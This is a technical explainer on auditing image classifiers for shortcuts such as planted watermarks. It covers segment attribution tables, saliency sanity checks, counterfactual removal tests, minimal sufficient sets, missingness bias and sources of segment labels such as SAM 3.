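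After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of layers, a bird was still recognisable in its gradient × input heatmap, because multiplying by the input carries the picture into the heatmap. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost at once. The rank correlation between the original and new heatmaps fell to zero when signs were included, though it stayed well above zero for absolute values.

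This is a better reason for averaging before taking the absolute value than the one Hinns and Martens give. Attributions with scrambled signs mostly cancel when averaged within a segment, so much of the image structure visible in the heatmap should not affect the values in the table.

The cancellation is weaker in small segments, though. If the values in a segment were independent noise with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, then $|\bar{a}_i|$ would average about

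$$\sigma \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi Z_i}}$$

or $0.080\sigma$ for an eye of 100 pixels and $0.016\sigma$ for a body of 2,500. The eye would rank above the body although the heatmap contained no information. Real heatmaps are not independent noise, so the size of the effect will differ, but an auditor should be suspicious of a table with all the smallest segments at the top. She can check by making the same table for a copy of the network with random weights.

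### Deep Taylor and the chihuahua result

Sixt and colleagues found a more serious problem for the chihuahua experiment. They tested methods that change the rules for passing relevance backwards, and Deep Taylor decomposition was among those whose heatmaps did not depend on the later layers of VGG16. A closely related method produced almost identical heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in the same photograph.

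The cause is mathematical. These methods multiply the relevance by one matrix per layer, and none of the matrices has negative entries. The product of many such matrices approaches a matrix of the form $C = c\gamma^\top$. For any starting vector $v$,

$$Cv = c\,(\gamma^\top v)$$

and $\gamma^\top v$ is a single number. The choice of class enters through $v$, so it can change the brightness of the heatmap but not its pattern, and normalising the heatmap removes the brightness too.

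A table built on such heatmaps would probably look much the same whichever class it explained. "Eyes first" may therefore describe what the early layers of VGG16 respond to rather than why it chooses "chihuahua". This reading fits the heatmaps' tendency to be brightest at the edges of segments, which was part of the reason Hinns and Martens had to widen their masks by two pixels. The agreement between six heatmap methods supports the table's ranking a little, but less than it would if absolute aggregation did not make the methods' rankings more similar.

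Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, showed that under the theory behind the method, the result depends on reference points that the user chooses for each layer. If these points stay constant near the layer's input, the method reduces to gradient × input. If they may vary with the input, a suitable choice can justify any heatmap.

The zebra experiment provides stronger evidence. LRP-Z is equivalent to gradient × input in networks built from common kinds of layers, and Sixt and colleagues found that it does depend on the later layers. The input image can still show through in the attributions, but every network in the series was tested on the same images, and only the training data changed. Edges in the watermark therefore cannot explain why its rank rose as watermarks became more common in training.

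### What later work has found about the checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) question these checks in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They argue that the original tests used pictures with a single object in the middle. Even a random network may respond mostly to that object, so similar heatmaps need not mean that the method is at fault. They built tasks in which only one of two objects determines the label, such as a picture of an espresso beside a picture of a baboon. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label and passed.

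Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that pure noise does extremely well on the parameter test, because two noise images have nothing in common. They also ran a second test for comparison, replacing the brightest regions of each image with blurred copies and measuring how far the prediction fell. Guided backpropagation and several forms of relevance propagation clearly beat plain gradients on this test, although they did worse on the parameter test. Several of the researchers helped develop relevance propagation, so they are not neutral, but their point about noise is hard to dispute. They accept the parameter test as a yes-or-no check but object to using it to rank methods.

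Binder and colleagues also show that we should expect some similarity after randomisation. If the early layers do not respond to a patch of grass, no random layer on top can make the grass affect the output. This is a fair defence of heatmaps that change only partly, but a much weaker defence of a method that gives nearly the same heatmap for a cat and a dog.

The result of the parameter test can depend on how the heatmaps are compared. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) applied the test to a vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. After complete randomisation, the network's built-in heatmap had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, which suggests a clear failure. But the overlap between the most important tenth of patches in the two maps was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap is probably the more relevant measure for a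 table that ranks segments.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) collects published results on the checks. In those results, gradients, gradient × input and integrated gradients (which averages gradients along a path from a blank image) pass, guided backpropagation fails, and the Grad-CAM family has mixed results. The paper has no entry for LIME or the common forms of SHAP, although Segment Attribution Tables accept heatmaps from both. According to the paper, the outcome also depends on the implementation, the architecture and the dataset, so an auditor should repeat the check on her own classifier even if a method has a published pass.

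## Removing named segments and writing rules from the results

An auditor can also test a classifier without heatmaps, by erasing the watermark from a horse photograph and comparing the classifier's outputs before and after. She needs only those outputs, so the test works on a commercial model that she can query but not inspect. Any change in the label certainly comes from the classifier, whereas some heatmaps hardly change when someone randomises the classifier's weights. However, the label may have changed because the edit left a patch unlike anything in the training data, rather than because the watermark was gone.

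### Counting the edits that change the label

In their 2024 paper, Hinns and Martens collect the results of such edits in a Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) table. A counterfactual here is an edited image that the classifier puts in a different class from the original. A segmentation model first divides every photograph into named segments. A program then edits the segments one at a time, runs the classifier after each edit, and counts the label changes under each name $l$:

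$$\mathrm{CoF}(l) = \sum_{x}\sum_{j} \mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{label}(S_x^j) = l \ \text{and}\ g(i_x, S_x^j) \neq c_x\right]$$

where $S_x^j$ is segment $j$ of image $i_x$, $c_x$ is the class that the classifier gave to the original, and $g(i_x, S_x^j)$ is the class it gives after the edit. The bracket counts as 1 if both conditions hold and as 0 otherwise.

The choice of edit should depend on what is being tested. Blurring destroys the texture of fur but does little to snow or still water, and it may leave a watermark legible. For watermarks, Hinns and Martens therefore use inpainting, in which an image generator fills the gap with something plausible. They also shift colours. In one experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits with a different background colour for each class, and it reached nearly 100% accuracy. Changing the background to the next class's colour changed the predicted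 label of every image. A heatmap could have shown that the background mattered, but not that the network was relying on its colour.

Hinns and Martens also used CoF tables on the climbing photographs of the BAR dataset. Their network scored 99.4% on the training photographs and 21.4% on the test photographs, where the settings differ. Using only the training photographs, they found that blurring rock accounted for 46.2% of all label changes in the climbing class, and blurring trees, next on the list, for 11.7%.

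### A percentage of what?

The 46.2% is a share of label changes, so it would be high even for a fairly weak cue if rock appeared in nearly every photograph. The ranking of segments also depends on which images are counted. Hinns and Martens put watermarks on 10% of the horse photographs in a set of horses and zebras, which is 5% of all the images. Erasing the watermark changed the label in 1.2% of all the images, compared with 5.3% for blurring trees and 4.6% for blurring grass. But among the images in which the segmentation model detected a watermark, erasing it changed the label in 24.5%, the highest rate for any name. These figures agree, since 24.5% of 5% is about 1.2%. As with Segment Attribution Tables, an auditor looking for a rare shortcut should use the average over images that contain it.

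Even then, the watermark barely stands out. The rate was 23.8% for banners, 21.7% for rock and 21.2% for sand, though only the watermark was planted. An auditor who didn't know that would have had at least four segments to investigate. The comparison is also uneven, because Hinns and Martens inpainted the watermarks but blurred the other segments.

A count of label changes also misses smaller effects. If erasing the watermark lowers the probability of "horse" from 0.99 to 0.55, the label stays the same, so the table doesn't show the drop.

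### The smallest set of objects that is enough

A CoF table shows which segments the classifier cannot do without. Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli (2026), in *Local-to-Global Logical Explanations for Deep Vision Models*, look instead for segments that are enough by themselves. Let $S$ be a set of named objects in image $x$, and let $x_S$ be the same picture with everything outside $S$ blurred. The set is *sufficient* for class $y$ if

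$$f_y(x_S) \geq 0.95\, f_y(x)$$

where $f_y$ is the class score. It is *minimally sufficient* if no smaller set inside it also passes.

Suppose a horse photograph contains a horse, a fence and a watermark, and its horse score is 10.0. A set must then score at least 9.5. The scores below are invented.

| Objects left sharp | Horse score | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| horse | 8.0 | no |
| fence | 2.0 | no |
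| watermark | 9.6 | yes |
| horse, fence | 9.7 | yes |

This photograph has two minimal sets, {watermark} and {horse, fence}. The set {horse, watermark} may also pass, but it isn't minimal because the watermark alone is enough.

A picture with 20 objects has over a million possible sets, so Vasu and colleagues use beam search, which follows only the most promising ones:

1. Start from the fully blurred picture and sharpen one object at a time.
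2. Save every set that passes the 95% test.
3. Of the sets that fail, keep the three with the highest scores, and add one more object to each.
4. Repeat until there is nothing left to add, then delete every saved set that contains a smaller saved set.

The search can miss some minimal sets. It also relies on the score rising as more of the picture becomes visible, which is usually but not always true.

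### From sets to rules

Greedy set cover combines the minimal sets of individual images into a global explanation. For the class "horse", the algorithm collects the minimal sets of all images classified as horses. It picks the set that occurs in the most images, adds it to the explanation as a clause, removes those images, and repeats until every image has a clause. Finding the shortest possible list of clauses is computationally infeasible, but the greedy list is at most about $\ln N$ times as long for $N$ images, or about 7 times for 1,000 images.

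Different classes can have the same clause, since a wall and a floor may be enough for a bedroom in one photograph and for a living room in another. Vasu and colleagues therefore also build a single ordered list of rules for all classes. At each step, the program chooses the set of objects whose remaining images come closest to all belonging to one class, breaking ties in favor of the set that covers the most images. It then adds a rule of the form "if these objects, then this class". The first rule that matches an image decides its class, and a final rule assigns everything else to the most common class.

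### The bedroom formula

For ADE20K, a collection of indoor and outdoor scenes in which people have outlined and named the objects, Vasu and colleagues print a formula for "Bedroom" with the clauses that apply to at least 3% of the images. The formula joins the clauses with "or", and the objects within a clause with "and":

| Clause | Share of bedroom images |
|---|---|
| bed | 26% |
| bed and wall | 25% |
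| background and wall | 7% |
| sofa and wall | 5% |
| wall alone | 4% |
| bed, floor and wall | 3% |

The clauses record the results of experiments. In 26% of the images, the bed alone kept 95% of the score, and in another 25%, both the bed and the wall were needed. The second clause therefore adds information, though in ordinary logic it would be redundant, because any picture with a wall and a bed has a bed.

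No two of the three clauses with a bed can apply to the same image, because each contains the one before it and only the smallest would be minimal. Adding their percentages therefore shows that a bed is part of a minimal set in at least 54% of the images. This is reassuring, and an auditor could put it in a report.

The clause "wall" is much harder to use. In 4% of the images, the model could predict "Bedroom" with everything except the wall blurred, but kitchens and living rooms have walls too. Rathore and Tadepalli, who use much the same method to produce rules for birds and cars, concede that one explanation may hold for several classes. *Beyond Local Explanations* (2025), an earlier paper from the same university, states that such an explanation doesn't provide a classification rule.

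The wall may have had flowered wallpaper, a detail missing from the segment's name. But the clause could also come from the editing. The sharp part of the picture ends where the bed begins, so its edge traces the bed's outline. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) shows that the shape of a mask can reveal the class of the hidden object, and points out that blurring preserves much of the information in a region. Vasu and colleagues soften the mask's edges because a mask can reveal the object, but the bed's outline is still visible.

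The algorithm also never applies the 95% test to the fully blurred picture. If that picture passed, every object would count as sufficient on its own, including the wall. An auditor who finds a clause naming only the wall should compute the fully blurred picture's score before trying to interpret the clause.

### How much of the behaviour the rules explain

Vasu and colleagues report that 20 clauses cover about 85% of the validation images, based on the classes "Street" and "Bedroom". A clause covers an image if it matches one of the image's own minimal sets. So for most new images, the search found a combination of names it had already found in the first set. Coverage is weak evidence of how informative the combinations are, since "wall" covers images just as well as "bed" does.

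Coverage also depends on the vocabulary. *Beyond Local Explanations* reports 99.3% coverage on a car dataset with nine part names, which allow only 511 combinations. Coverage was lower on ADE20K, which has 150 names. The clause "background, cabinet, wall" for kitchens applied to 15% of the training images there but 3% of the test images.

The ordered list is a stricter test, because it has to name the right class. Vasu and colleagues describe its accuracy as the share of images on which it matches the classifier's decision:

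| Dataset | VGG-19 (convolutional) | ViT-B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K, ten scene classes | 73.5% | 75.7% |
| Pascal-Parts, objects described by their parts | 50.3% | 53.5% |

They then argue that, since the classifiers are about 90% accurate, the list explains about 85% of their behaviour. The figure seems to come from dividing 75.7 by 90, which gives 84%. But if the list matches 75.7% of the classifier's decisions, it reproduces 75.7% of the behaviour, and the classifier's accuracy is irrelevant. The division would make more sense if they had scored the list against the true labels, but even then it wouldn't measure agreement. A list that is right on 75.7% of images and a classifier that is right on 90% could agree on between 65.7% and 85.7% of them. For Pascal-Parts, the same division gives only 59%.

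Removing all the objects in an image's minimal sets together gives better support for the method. On ADE20K, this reduced the score to an average of 11% of its original value for VGG-19 and 31% for the transformer. The named objects therefore seem to contain most of the evidence the model uses, at least for VGG-19.

The rules can only list objects that are present. A classifier trained on watermarked horses and clean zebras may treat the absence of a watermark as evidence for "zebra", but the formula for "zebra" cannot include that absence. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes a classifier that appears to treat the absence of a colourful patch as evidence for "malignant". On images with the bias reversed, correcting only for the presence of the patch raised the average result from 0.41 to 0.46, while correcting for its absence as well raised it to 0.64.

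### OCCAM

Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026), in *OCCAM*, remove one concept at a time and record how far the score falls, so they also capture effects that leave the label unchanged. Nobody has to write a vocabulary in advance. For each image, a language model that accepts pictures proposes names, SAM 3 (a segmentation model that accepts text) looks for each of them, and an inpainting model paints over what it finds. The contribution of concept $k$ in image $x$ is

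$$s_{x,k} = f_{\hat{y}}(x) - f_{\hat{y}}(\tilde{x}_k)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the class that the classifier predicted for the original and $\tilde{x}_k$ is the picture without the concept.

The results go into a graph that links classes, images, concepts and individual removals. An auditor can query it for, for example, the average drop per concept over all images of one class, then view the edited images used to compute that average. A language model can also write a report from the query results. One report on macaws lists "parrot", "avian", "tropical bird", "macaw" and "plumage" as having very large average drops and "beak" and "eye" as having very small ones. The report suggests that the classifier doesn't rely mainly on the shape of the beak or eye. But the first four names probably all refer to the whole bird, and a classifier can be expected to be less confident that an image shows a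 macaw when the whole bird has been painted over.

Russo and colleagues compare OCCAM with CE-FAM, which locates concepts using the classifier's activations, on 15,380 images from the Broden dataset. For ResNet50, a common convolutional network, the largest drop in confidence from removing any one concept averaged 93.9% for OCCAM and 84.1% for CE-FAM. The average drop over all concepts was 47.2% for OCCAM and 44.2% for CE-FAM. Russo and colleagues did not adjust these figures for mask size and excluded only masks that covered at least 99% of the image, so a mask covering 95% would have counted as a concept.

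The regions OCCAM located matched regions drawn by people better than CE-FAM's did on one of three measures for ResNet50 and on none for a vision transformer. However, CE-FAM has the advantage of access to the classifier's internals.

They also asked four language models and 30 people to rate reports on five classes, using a scale of 1 to 5. Reports based on the graph averaged 4.78, compared with 4.31 for those based on plain text summaries of the same results. But the judges rated how well a report fitted a set of images, and a report can fit the images well and still misdescribe the classifier.

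### Edited pictures are unlike the training data

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) found that classifiers often don't treat an edited region as absent, although all of these methods assume they do. When the researchers blacked out small squares of ordinary photographs, a ResNet-50 tended to predict "maze" or "crossword puzzle". Its predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant squares first, and with a quarter of the image gone, the predictions were largely unrelated to its subject. Jain and colleagues call this distortion missingness bias.

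The bias can be dangerous in medical uses. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a classifier that correctly labels a brain scan "tumor" but changes the label to "healthy" when irrelevant parts are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. They also find that the bias depends strongly on how much of the image is missing. This is a bigger problem for the logical rules than for CoF tables or OCCAM, because a minimal set typically has about three objects and the rest of the image is blurred.

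Inpainting is the most common remedy. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) reports that inpainting produced more plausible images than grey patches or blur, and explanations that were about as accurate or better. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) argues the same for wildlife images. Vasu and colleagues plan to replace their blurring with inpainting.

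Russo and colleagues respond to the objection by computing the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images, between the original and inpainted images. It was 0.76 on Broden and 1.20 on a second dataset, and they conclude that the drops in confidence are real effects of the removals. The low values suggest that the inpainted images look natural as a group, but FID does not measure whether the concept is gone. Balasubramanian and Feizi warn that an inpainting model may paint a dog's snout back where it removed one, and such pictures would still give a very low FID. Inpainting can also make unintended changes. When Hinns and Martens replaced water with grass in boat photographs, one of the edited images had altered faces and stray text.

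Other remedies work inside the classifier. A vision transformer processes an image as separate patches, so Jain and colleagues leave out the patches they want to remove. The transformer kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image missing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) recommends the same technique for finding shortcuts. Balasubramanian and Feizi do something similar for convolutional networks by hiding the region at every layer. Both techniques require access to the network, so the auditor loses the main practical advantage of editing images.

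Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that needs only the classifier's outputs. They train a small linear layer to adjust the scores for edited pictures so that the predictions match those for the originals. This often reduced the bias more than retraining the whole classifier did. It may also hide some real effects, because the layer is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the removed patches contained the evidence for it.

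### Large masks and small ones

Removing a horse's body takes away far more of the picture than removing a watermark does, regardless of how much the classifier relies on each. Dividing each drop in the classifier's score by the area of the mask can reverse the order of the two segments, as averaging per pixel does in Segment Attribution Tables.

Russo and colleagues record the area of every mask. In an experiment with CLIP models, which classify images by comparing them with text, they also use a score adjusted for size, so that concepts don't rank high just because they cover much of the image. This adjustment is reasonable for ranking concepts, although dividing by area can favour tiny segments too strongly.

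A more direct check is to remove an unrelated region of the same size. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) compares masking 12.5% of the image that seemed important for the task with masking a random 12.5%. Masking the important regions usually reduced accuracy more. On a finer grid, however, random masking sometimes reduced it more, which the paper suggests may be because the masking itself disturbed the classifier. Balasubramanian and Feizi saw the same reversal and attribute it to the mask's pattern, because scattered black squares look more like a crossword than one solid patch does. The comparison region should therefore match the segment in shape as well as area.

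### When either of two cues is enough

Removing segments one at a time can miss redundant evidence. If a network recognises a horse equally well from the animal or from the watermark, erasing either one alone changes nothing because the other is still there. Both would get a contribution near zero, and the auditor might conclude that the network uses neither. This may partly explain why erasing the watermark changed the label in only 24.5% of cases in the experiment of Hinns and Martens. They note that a search could look for combinations of segments, but they tested only single ones.

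Minimal sufficient sets handle this problem well. The animal and the watermark would each pass the 95% test alone, so both would appear in the formula. Rathore and Tadepalli show three minimal sets for a single photograph of a bee-eater, which suggests duplicate evidence is common.

Russo and colleagues address this by removing several concepts together. They removed one, two and then all three of each CLIP model's most influential concepts from every image. For one model, accuracy fell from 69% to 23%, then 11%, then 7%. The accuracy of SigLIP, a similar model, fell from 78% to 14%, and they suggest that it relies on more of the picture. They don't report a comparison with removing random regions of the same size, so it's unclear how much of the fall comes from losing the concepts and how much from losing so much of the image.

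Testing combinations also takes many tests. A photograph with 12 segments has 66 pairs and 220 triples, and every additional removal makes the picture less like the training data. An auditor who already suspects the watermark can run fewer tests by adding it to pictures of other things, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the sports car. The car picture contains no horse that could make the watermark redundant, and adding a small mark leaves most of the picture unchanged.

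## Where segment labels come from and how they go wrong

A program needs a labelled mask of a watermark to erase it or to average a heatmap over it. The classifier doesn't supply the mask or the label, and a mistake in either carries over into the explanation. People can label every photograph by hand, a program can copy labels from a small labelled sample, or a segmentation model can search for a phrase the auditor types. The auditor has more to check when people do less of this work by hand.

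### Labels drawn by hand

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) built the Broden dataset from five older collections to find out which concepts a network's individual units respond to. It has labels for 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. The stated total is 1,197 concepts, fewer than the sum of the categories, perhaps because some words belong to more than one. The average colour appears in 59,250 images, so the dataset has at least that many.

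A pixel in Broden can have several labels. One of the older collections it draws on uses the label "left front cat leg", which Broden splits into "cat" and "leg". A black pixel in that leg is also labelled "black". Dropping "left" and "front" puts more legs under one name, but an auditor can no longer ask about front legs alone. Bau and colleagues also merged synonyms, apart from 29 that were too general, such as "machine" for "car".

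ADE20K, one of the five sources, labels each photograph's scene, such as "bedroom", as well as the objects in it. PartImageNet covers fewer kinds of things in more detail. Its pixel-level labels mark parts, such as a bird's head or wing, in about 24,000 photographs from 158 ImageNet classes.

An auditor can use these labels only for concepts on the list, and only on the photographs that come with them. Labelling her own photographs would take a long time. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *SAM 3*, timed annotators who received a photograph and a phrase and had to outline everything that matched. The average was 90 seconds, although most of the phrases matched nothing in the picture. At that rate, 10,000 photographs and twelve names would take 3,000 hours. (The phrases were unusual names of food, which annotators sometimes had to look up, so "eye" and "mane" would probably go faster.)

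### Copying labels from a small sample

Rathore and Tadepalli had people label 15% of the photographs in each class of a bird dataset, or about nine per species, and copied the part names to the rest. Their program works in four steps:

1. Divide an unlabelled photograph into small patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Find the labelled photographs that look most like it. The matching works well only between similar pictures, for instance two birds facing the same way.
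3. Describe every position in both photographs by a network's activations there, taken from several layers and stretched to the same size.
4. Match the centre of each patch to a position in the labelled photograph, and copy the part name from that position.

The confidence in a match depends partly on appearance. If $f$ and $f'$ are the activations at the two positions, the appearance score is

$$p_a = \max\left(0, \frac{f \cdot f'}{\|f\|\,\|f'\|}\right)^d$$

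The fraction is 1 if the two sets of activations point in the same direction, and a larger $d$ penalises imperfect matches more heavily. The other part uses geometry. Every possible match implies a shift from one photograph to the other, and the program favours matches whose shift agrees with many others. If most of the bird has moved 20 pixels to the right, a match between a dark beak and a dark claw gets a lower confidence, even if they look alike, because it implies a quite different shift.

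This probably makes the method a poor choice for watermarks. If the watermark is at the top left in one photograph and at the bottom right in the other, the correct match implies a different shift from the rest of the picture. Rathore and Tadepalli tested only parts of objects.

On PartImageNet, the copied labels were right 84.28% of the time, averaged over 158 categories. Among the six categories listed, accuracy ranged from 84.1% for Walker hounds to 95.0% for sports cars. These figures measure the share of patches labeled correctly, so large parts count more than small ones. If a bird covers 50 patches and its eye covers one, a program that mislabeled every eye would lose only two percentage points. An auditor who wants a separate row for eyes therefore needs the accuracy for eyes alone.

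### Segments without names

Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Explain Any Concept*, showed that the unnamed segments from the original Segment Anything Model (SAM) are enough to explain a single image. They used SAM to divide the photograph, then estimated each segment's Shapley value, its average contribution to the classifier's output, which SHAP also computes. Estimating these values with the classifier itself took more than 24 hours for one photograph, so they trained a small substitute for each photograph that reuses the classifier's last layer. This cut the time to about four minutes.

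The explanations were tested by starting from a masked picture and revealing the segments from most to least important. The average score as segments were revealed was 83.4% on ImageNet, compared with 76.6% for LIME, the best alternative tested. Graduate students who compared eight explanations per photograph preferred those made with SAM for 137 of 200 photographs.

Sun and colleagues call the segments "concepts", but the segments have no names, so the results can't be pooled across photographs. They describe the method as local, and the substitute model is also valid only for the photograph it was trained on.

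### Asking for segments by name

A detector that accepts text can supply the missing names. In Grounded SAM, for example, the detector Grounding DINO draws a box around whatever matches a phrase, and SAM then traces the object inside the box. DINO-X is a later model that also accepts text.

SAM 3, which Meta released in November 2025, does both jobs in one model. It takes a short noun phrase such as "yellow school bus" and returns a separate mask for every matching object. For each candidate object, it multiplies two estimates:

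$$P(\text{match}) = P(\text{phrase applies to the image}) \times P(\text{match} \mid \text{phrase applies})$$

SAM 3 scores each candidate segment by multiplying the probability that the concept appears in the photograph, which is the same for all candidates, by the probability that the candidate is an instance of it. If these are 60% for "watermark" and 80% for a particular mark, the score is 48%, below the 50% threshold that Carion and colleagues use in their tests. This threshold can therefore exclude a faint watermark even though the model has located it.

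Carion and colleagues trained SAM 3 on 5.2 million images with 4 million different phrases and 52 million masks. AI models proposed the phrases and drew the masks. Human and AI checkers then judged whether each mask matched its phrase and whether any instance was missing, and people corrected the failures. The training data also include many phrases for things that are not in the image but are easily confused with something that is. A second, synthetic set has 1.4 billion masks that no person checked.

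They measure accuracy by multiplying two quantities. One is how well the masks match in images that contain the thing, and the other is how well the model judges whether the thing is there at all. On their main benchmark, out of a possible 100, the scores were:

| Labeller | Score |
|---|---|
| People | 72.8 |
| SAM 3 | 54.1 |
| DINO-X | 21.3 |
| Grounding DINO (small version) with SAM | 3.3 |

People score well below 100 because they disagree about what a phrase covers, for instance whether "mirror" includes the frame. The gap between SAM 3 and the older models may be large partly because Carion and colleagues built the benchmark in much the same way as SAM 3's training data. On COCO, an older dataset of everyday objects, SAM 3 scored 56.4 for drawing boxes and DINO-X scored 56.0. But an auditor is more likely to need unusual phrases than the everyday names in COCO.

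Carion and colleagues report that SAM 3 has difficulty with specialised names, such as aircraft types and medical terms, and with unusual kinds of pictures, such as thermal images. It also accepts only one or two attributes per phrase. On a collection of specialised datasets, its score for drawing boxes rose from 15.2 to 36.5 after training on ten examples, so an auditor of a medical classifier will probably have to label some images herself. She can also correct SAM 3 on individual photographs by boxing an object that it missed or wrongly included. Three such boxes raised the benchmark score by 21.6 points, but this method requires her to look at each photograph.

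### Who writes the list of names

Someone still has to decide what to ask for. A language model can quickly list an animal's typical parts, as one did for Hinns and Martens, but a watermark isn't a typical part of a zebra. They knew to add it only because they had planted it. The language model in OCCAM receives each picture before it proposes names, so those names may include an unexpected watermark.

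In FLUENT, the system of Mirhaji and colleagues, domain experts write the list of concepts and the rules that combine them. For example, a green metallic sweat bee has a green head and thorax and pollen on its hind legs, but no fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs. FLUENT selects the rule that best fits an image, given the classifier's label and the outputs of separately trained concept predictors. The resulting explanation uses terms an entomologist would use, but Mirhaji and colleagues state that the rule does not reconstruct how the classifier decided. Experts on bees will naturally list features of bees, so if the classifier relied on the flower in the background, no rule could include it.

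The list also fixes how detailed the answer can be. La Rosa and Gilpin, in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, describe individual units of a network by formulas such as "(cat and white) or dog", chosen so that the named regions overlap with the places where the unit is active. For a network that recognises bird species, they compared three sources of names:

- With ADE20K's photographs and labels, the best-matching names included "pool table" and "car".
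- With a segmentation model limited to the names in COCO, they got names such as "bird" and "animal".
- With a list written for the task, they got species, colours and parts of birds.

One hundred people rated the explanations from 1 to 5. For relevance to the task, the average ratings were 1.51, 2.59 and 4.30, in that order. But the general names scored higher than the task-specific ones, 3.83 to 3.32, on whether the thing named appeared in the highlighted regions. "Bird" is nearly always correct for a photograph of a bird, so a check on correctness alone would favour the least informative list.

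Names at different levels can also overlap. The training data for SAM 3 label every canoe as a boat too, so an auditor who asks for both will probably get the same pixels twice. La Rosa and Gilpin avoid this within a list by giving each pixel only the name that fits best, and they use separate lists for objects, parts and colours. But every pixel then gets a name, so if "watermark" is not on the list, a watermark's pixels get the closest listed name, even if it fits poorly.

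### A segmenter that misses half the watermarks

Suppose that 20 of 100 horse photographs have a watermark, and that its mean attribution is 0.030 wherever it appears. With perfect masks, the average over the watermarked photographs is 0.030, and the average over all 100, counting absences as zero, is 0.006. Now suppose that the segmentation model finds only 10 of the 20. If the misses are random, the first average stays at 0.030, but the second falls to

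$$\frac{10 \times 0.030}{100} = 0.003$$

The misses are unlikely to be random, since faint watermarks are harder to find. Suppose the ten bold watermarks have an attribution of 0.045 and the ten faint ones 0.015, and the model finds only the bold ones. The average over photographs with a detected watermark then rises to 0.045, which overstates the watermark's influence. The average over all photographs falls to 0.0045, which understates it.

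The attribution from the missed watermarks may also end up under another name. Say that a watermark of 1,000 pixels lies on 10,000 pixels of grass with a mean attribution of 0.001. If the model labels the whole area "grass", the mean for grass in that photograph becomes

$$\frac{10{,}000 \times 0.001 + 1{,}000 \times 0.030}{11{,}000} \approx 0.0036$$

which is more than three times its true value. The auditor might then conclude that the classifier recognises horses by the meadow.

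False alarms lower the average over detections. If the model finds all 20 watermarks but also labels ten road signs as watermarks, each with an attribution of 0.002, the average falls from 0.030 to about 0.021.

When the auditor erases segments instead of averaging heatmaps, a partial miss can be worse than a complete one. If a photograph has two watermarks and the segmentation model finds only one, erasing it leaves the other. The predicted label may then stay the same, and the test counts as evidence that watermarks don't matter.

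To estimate how many watermarks the model misses, the auditor has to check a random sample of all the photographs, because those with detections exclude the photographs where the model missed the watermark completely. If she finds 20 watermarks by eye and the model found 10 of them, the estimated detection rate is 50%, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. She could then double the average influence over all photographs, from 0.003 to 0.006, but this is correct only if the missed watermarks have the same influence as the detected ones.

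FLUENT includes a correction of this kind. Suppose that half of all bees have pollen, and that a concept predictor misses it on 40% of those bees and reports it on 5% of the others. If the predictor reports no pollen, a rule that requires pollen gets a factor of $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.20$, and a rule that requires its absence gets $0.95 \times 0.5 = 0.475$. The first rule loses support, but a single missed detection doesn't exclude it.

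The correction depends on accurate error rates. With one network, the concept predictors averaged 96.4% accuracy on their own test photographs and the classifier was right on 99.7% of the bees, yet FLUENT chose the expected rule for only 85.8%. Mirhaji and colleagues suggest that pollen or hair may be hidden or out of view in field photographs. Some of these errors may not be FLUENT's, because the expected rule was based on the bee's species group; nobody had checked which features were visible in each picture.

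### Wrong names and whole objects in place of parts

La Rosa and Gilpin also measured how much an explanation changes when a model does the labelling instead of people. They explained 512 units of a scene-recognition network twice on the same ADE20K photographs, once with the human labels and once with masks from an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which accepts any text as a name. They did this separately for five ranges of activation. From the weakest range to the strongest, the two sets of explanations shared 86%, 91%, 82%, 70% and 56% of their names.

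In the strongest activation range, which is the most interesting, almost half of the names differed between the explanations based on machine labels and those based on human labels. Agreement in the weakest range means little, because explanations there are often uninformative defaults. Yet the machine labels did not fit the activations any worse. In the strongest range, the average overlap between the named regions and the active regions was 0.079 with machine labels and 0.070 with human labels, so an auditor couldn't tell from the overlap that the two explanations named different things.

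Some of the differences were plain mistakes, such as vertical tanks that the model labelled "arcade machine". La Rosa and Gilpin consider these easy to spot by looking at the pictures. More often, both names were defensible, as when the human labels gave "CD player" and the model gave "video player". They trace 12% of the names to differences in how finely people and the model divide things up. Another 17% were pairs of names that often occur in the same pictures, and 19% were pairs that rarely or never do. (The three figures add up to 48%, slightly more than the 44% that should differ.)

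In some cases neither set of labels had the right word. One unit seemed to respond to shops and shop windows, but ADE20K has no such label, so both explanations used related names such as "trader name". After La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing names to the list, the new explanation included them and overlapped better with the activations. The auditor can safely add guesses, because a name that doesn't fit would go unused, but she has to look at the pictures first to know what is missing.

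A segmentation model may also return the whole object when the auditor asked for a part. Suppose it outlines the entire horse for "mane". If the mane's mean attribution is 0.005 and the horse's is 0.004, the row for "mane" in a table of averages hardly changes. In a removal test, though, the program would erase the whole horse, which would almost certainly change the predicted label and make the mane appear essential. The auditor can detect this error by comparing the two masks, which should not cover nearly the same pixels.

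### Concepts with no outline

In Broden, people applied texture labels such as "striped" to whole images, as they did with scene labels. If one photograph is labelled both "striped" and "kitchen", the two masks are identical. Averaging a heatmap over either mask gives the same number, and removing either segment removes the entire picture.

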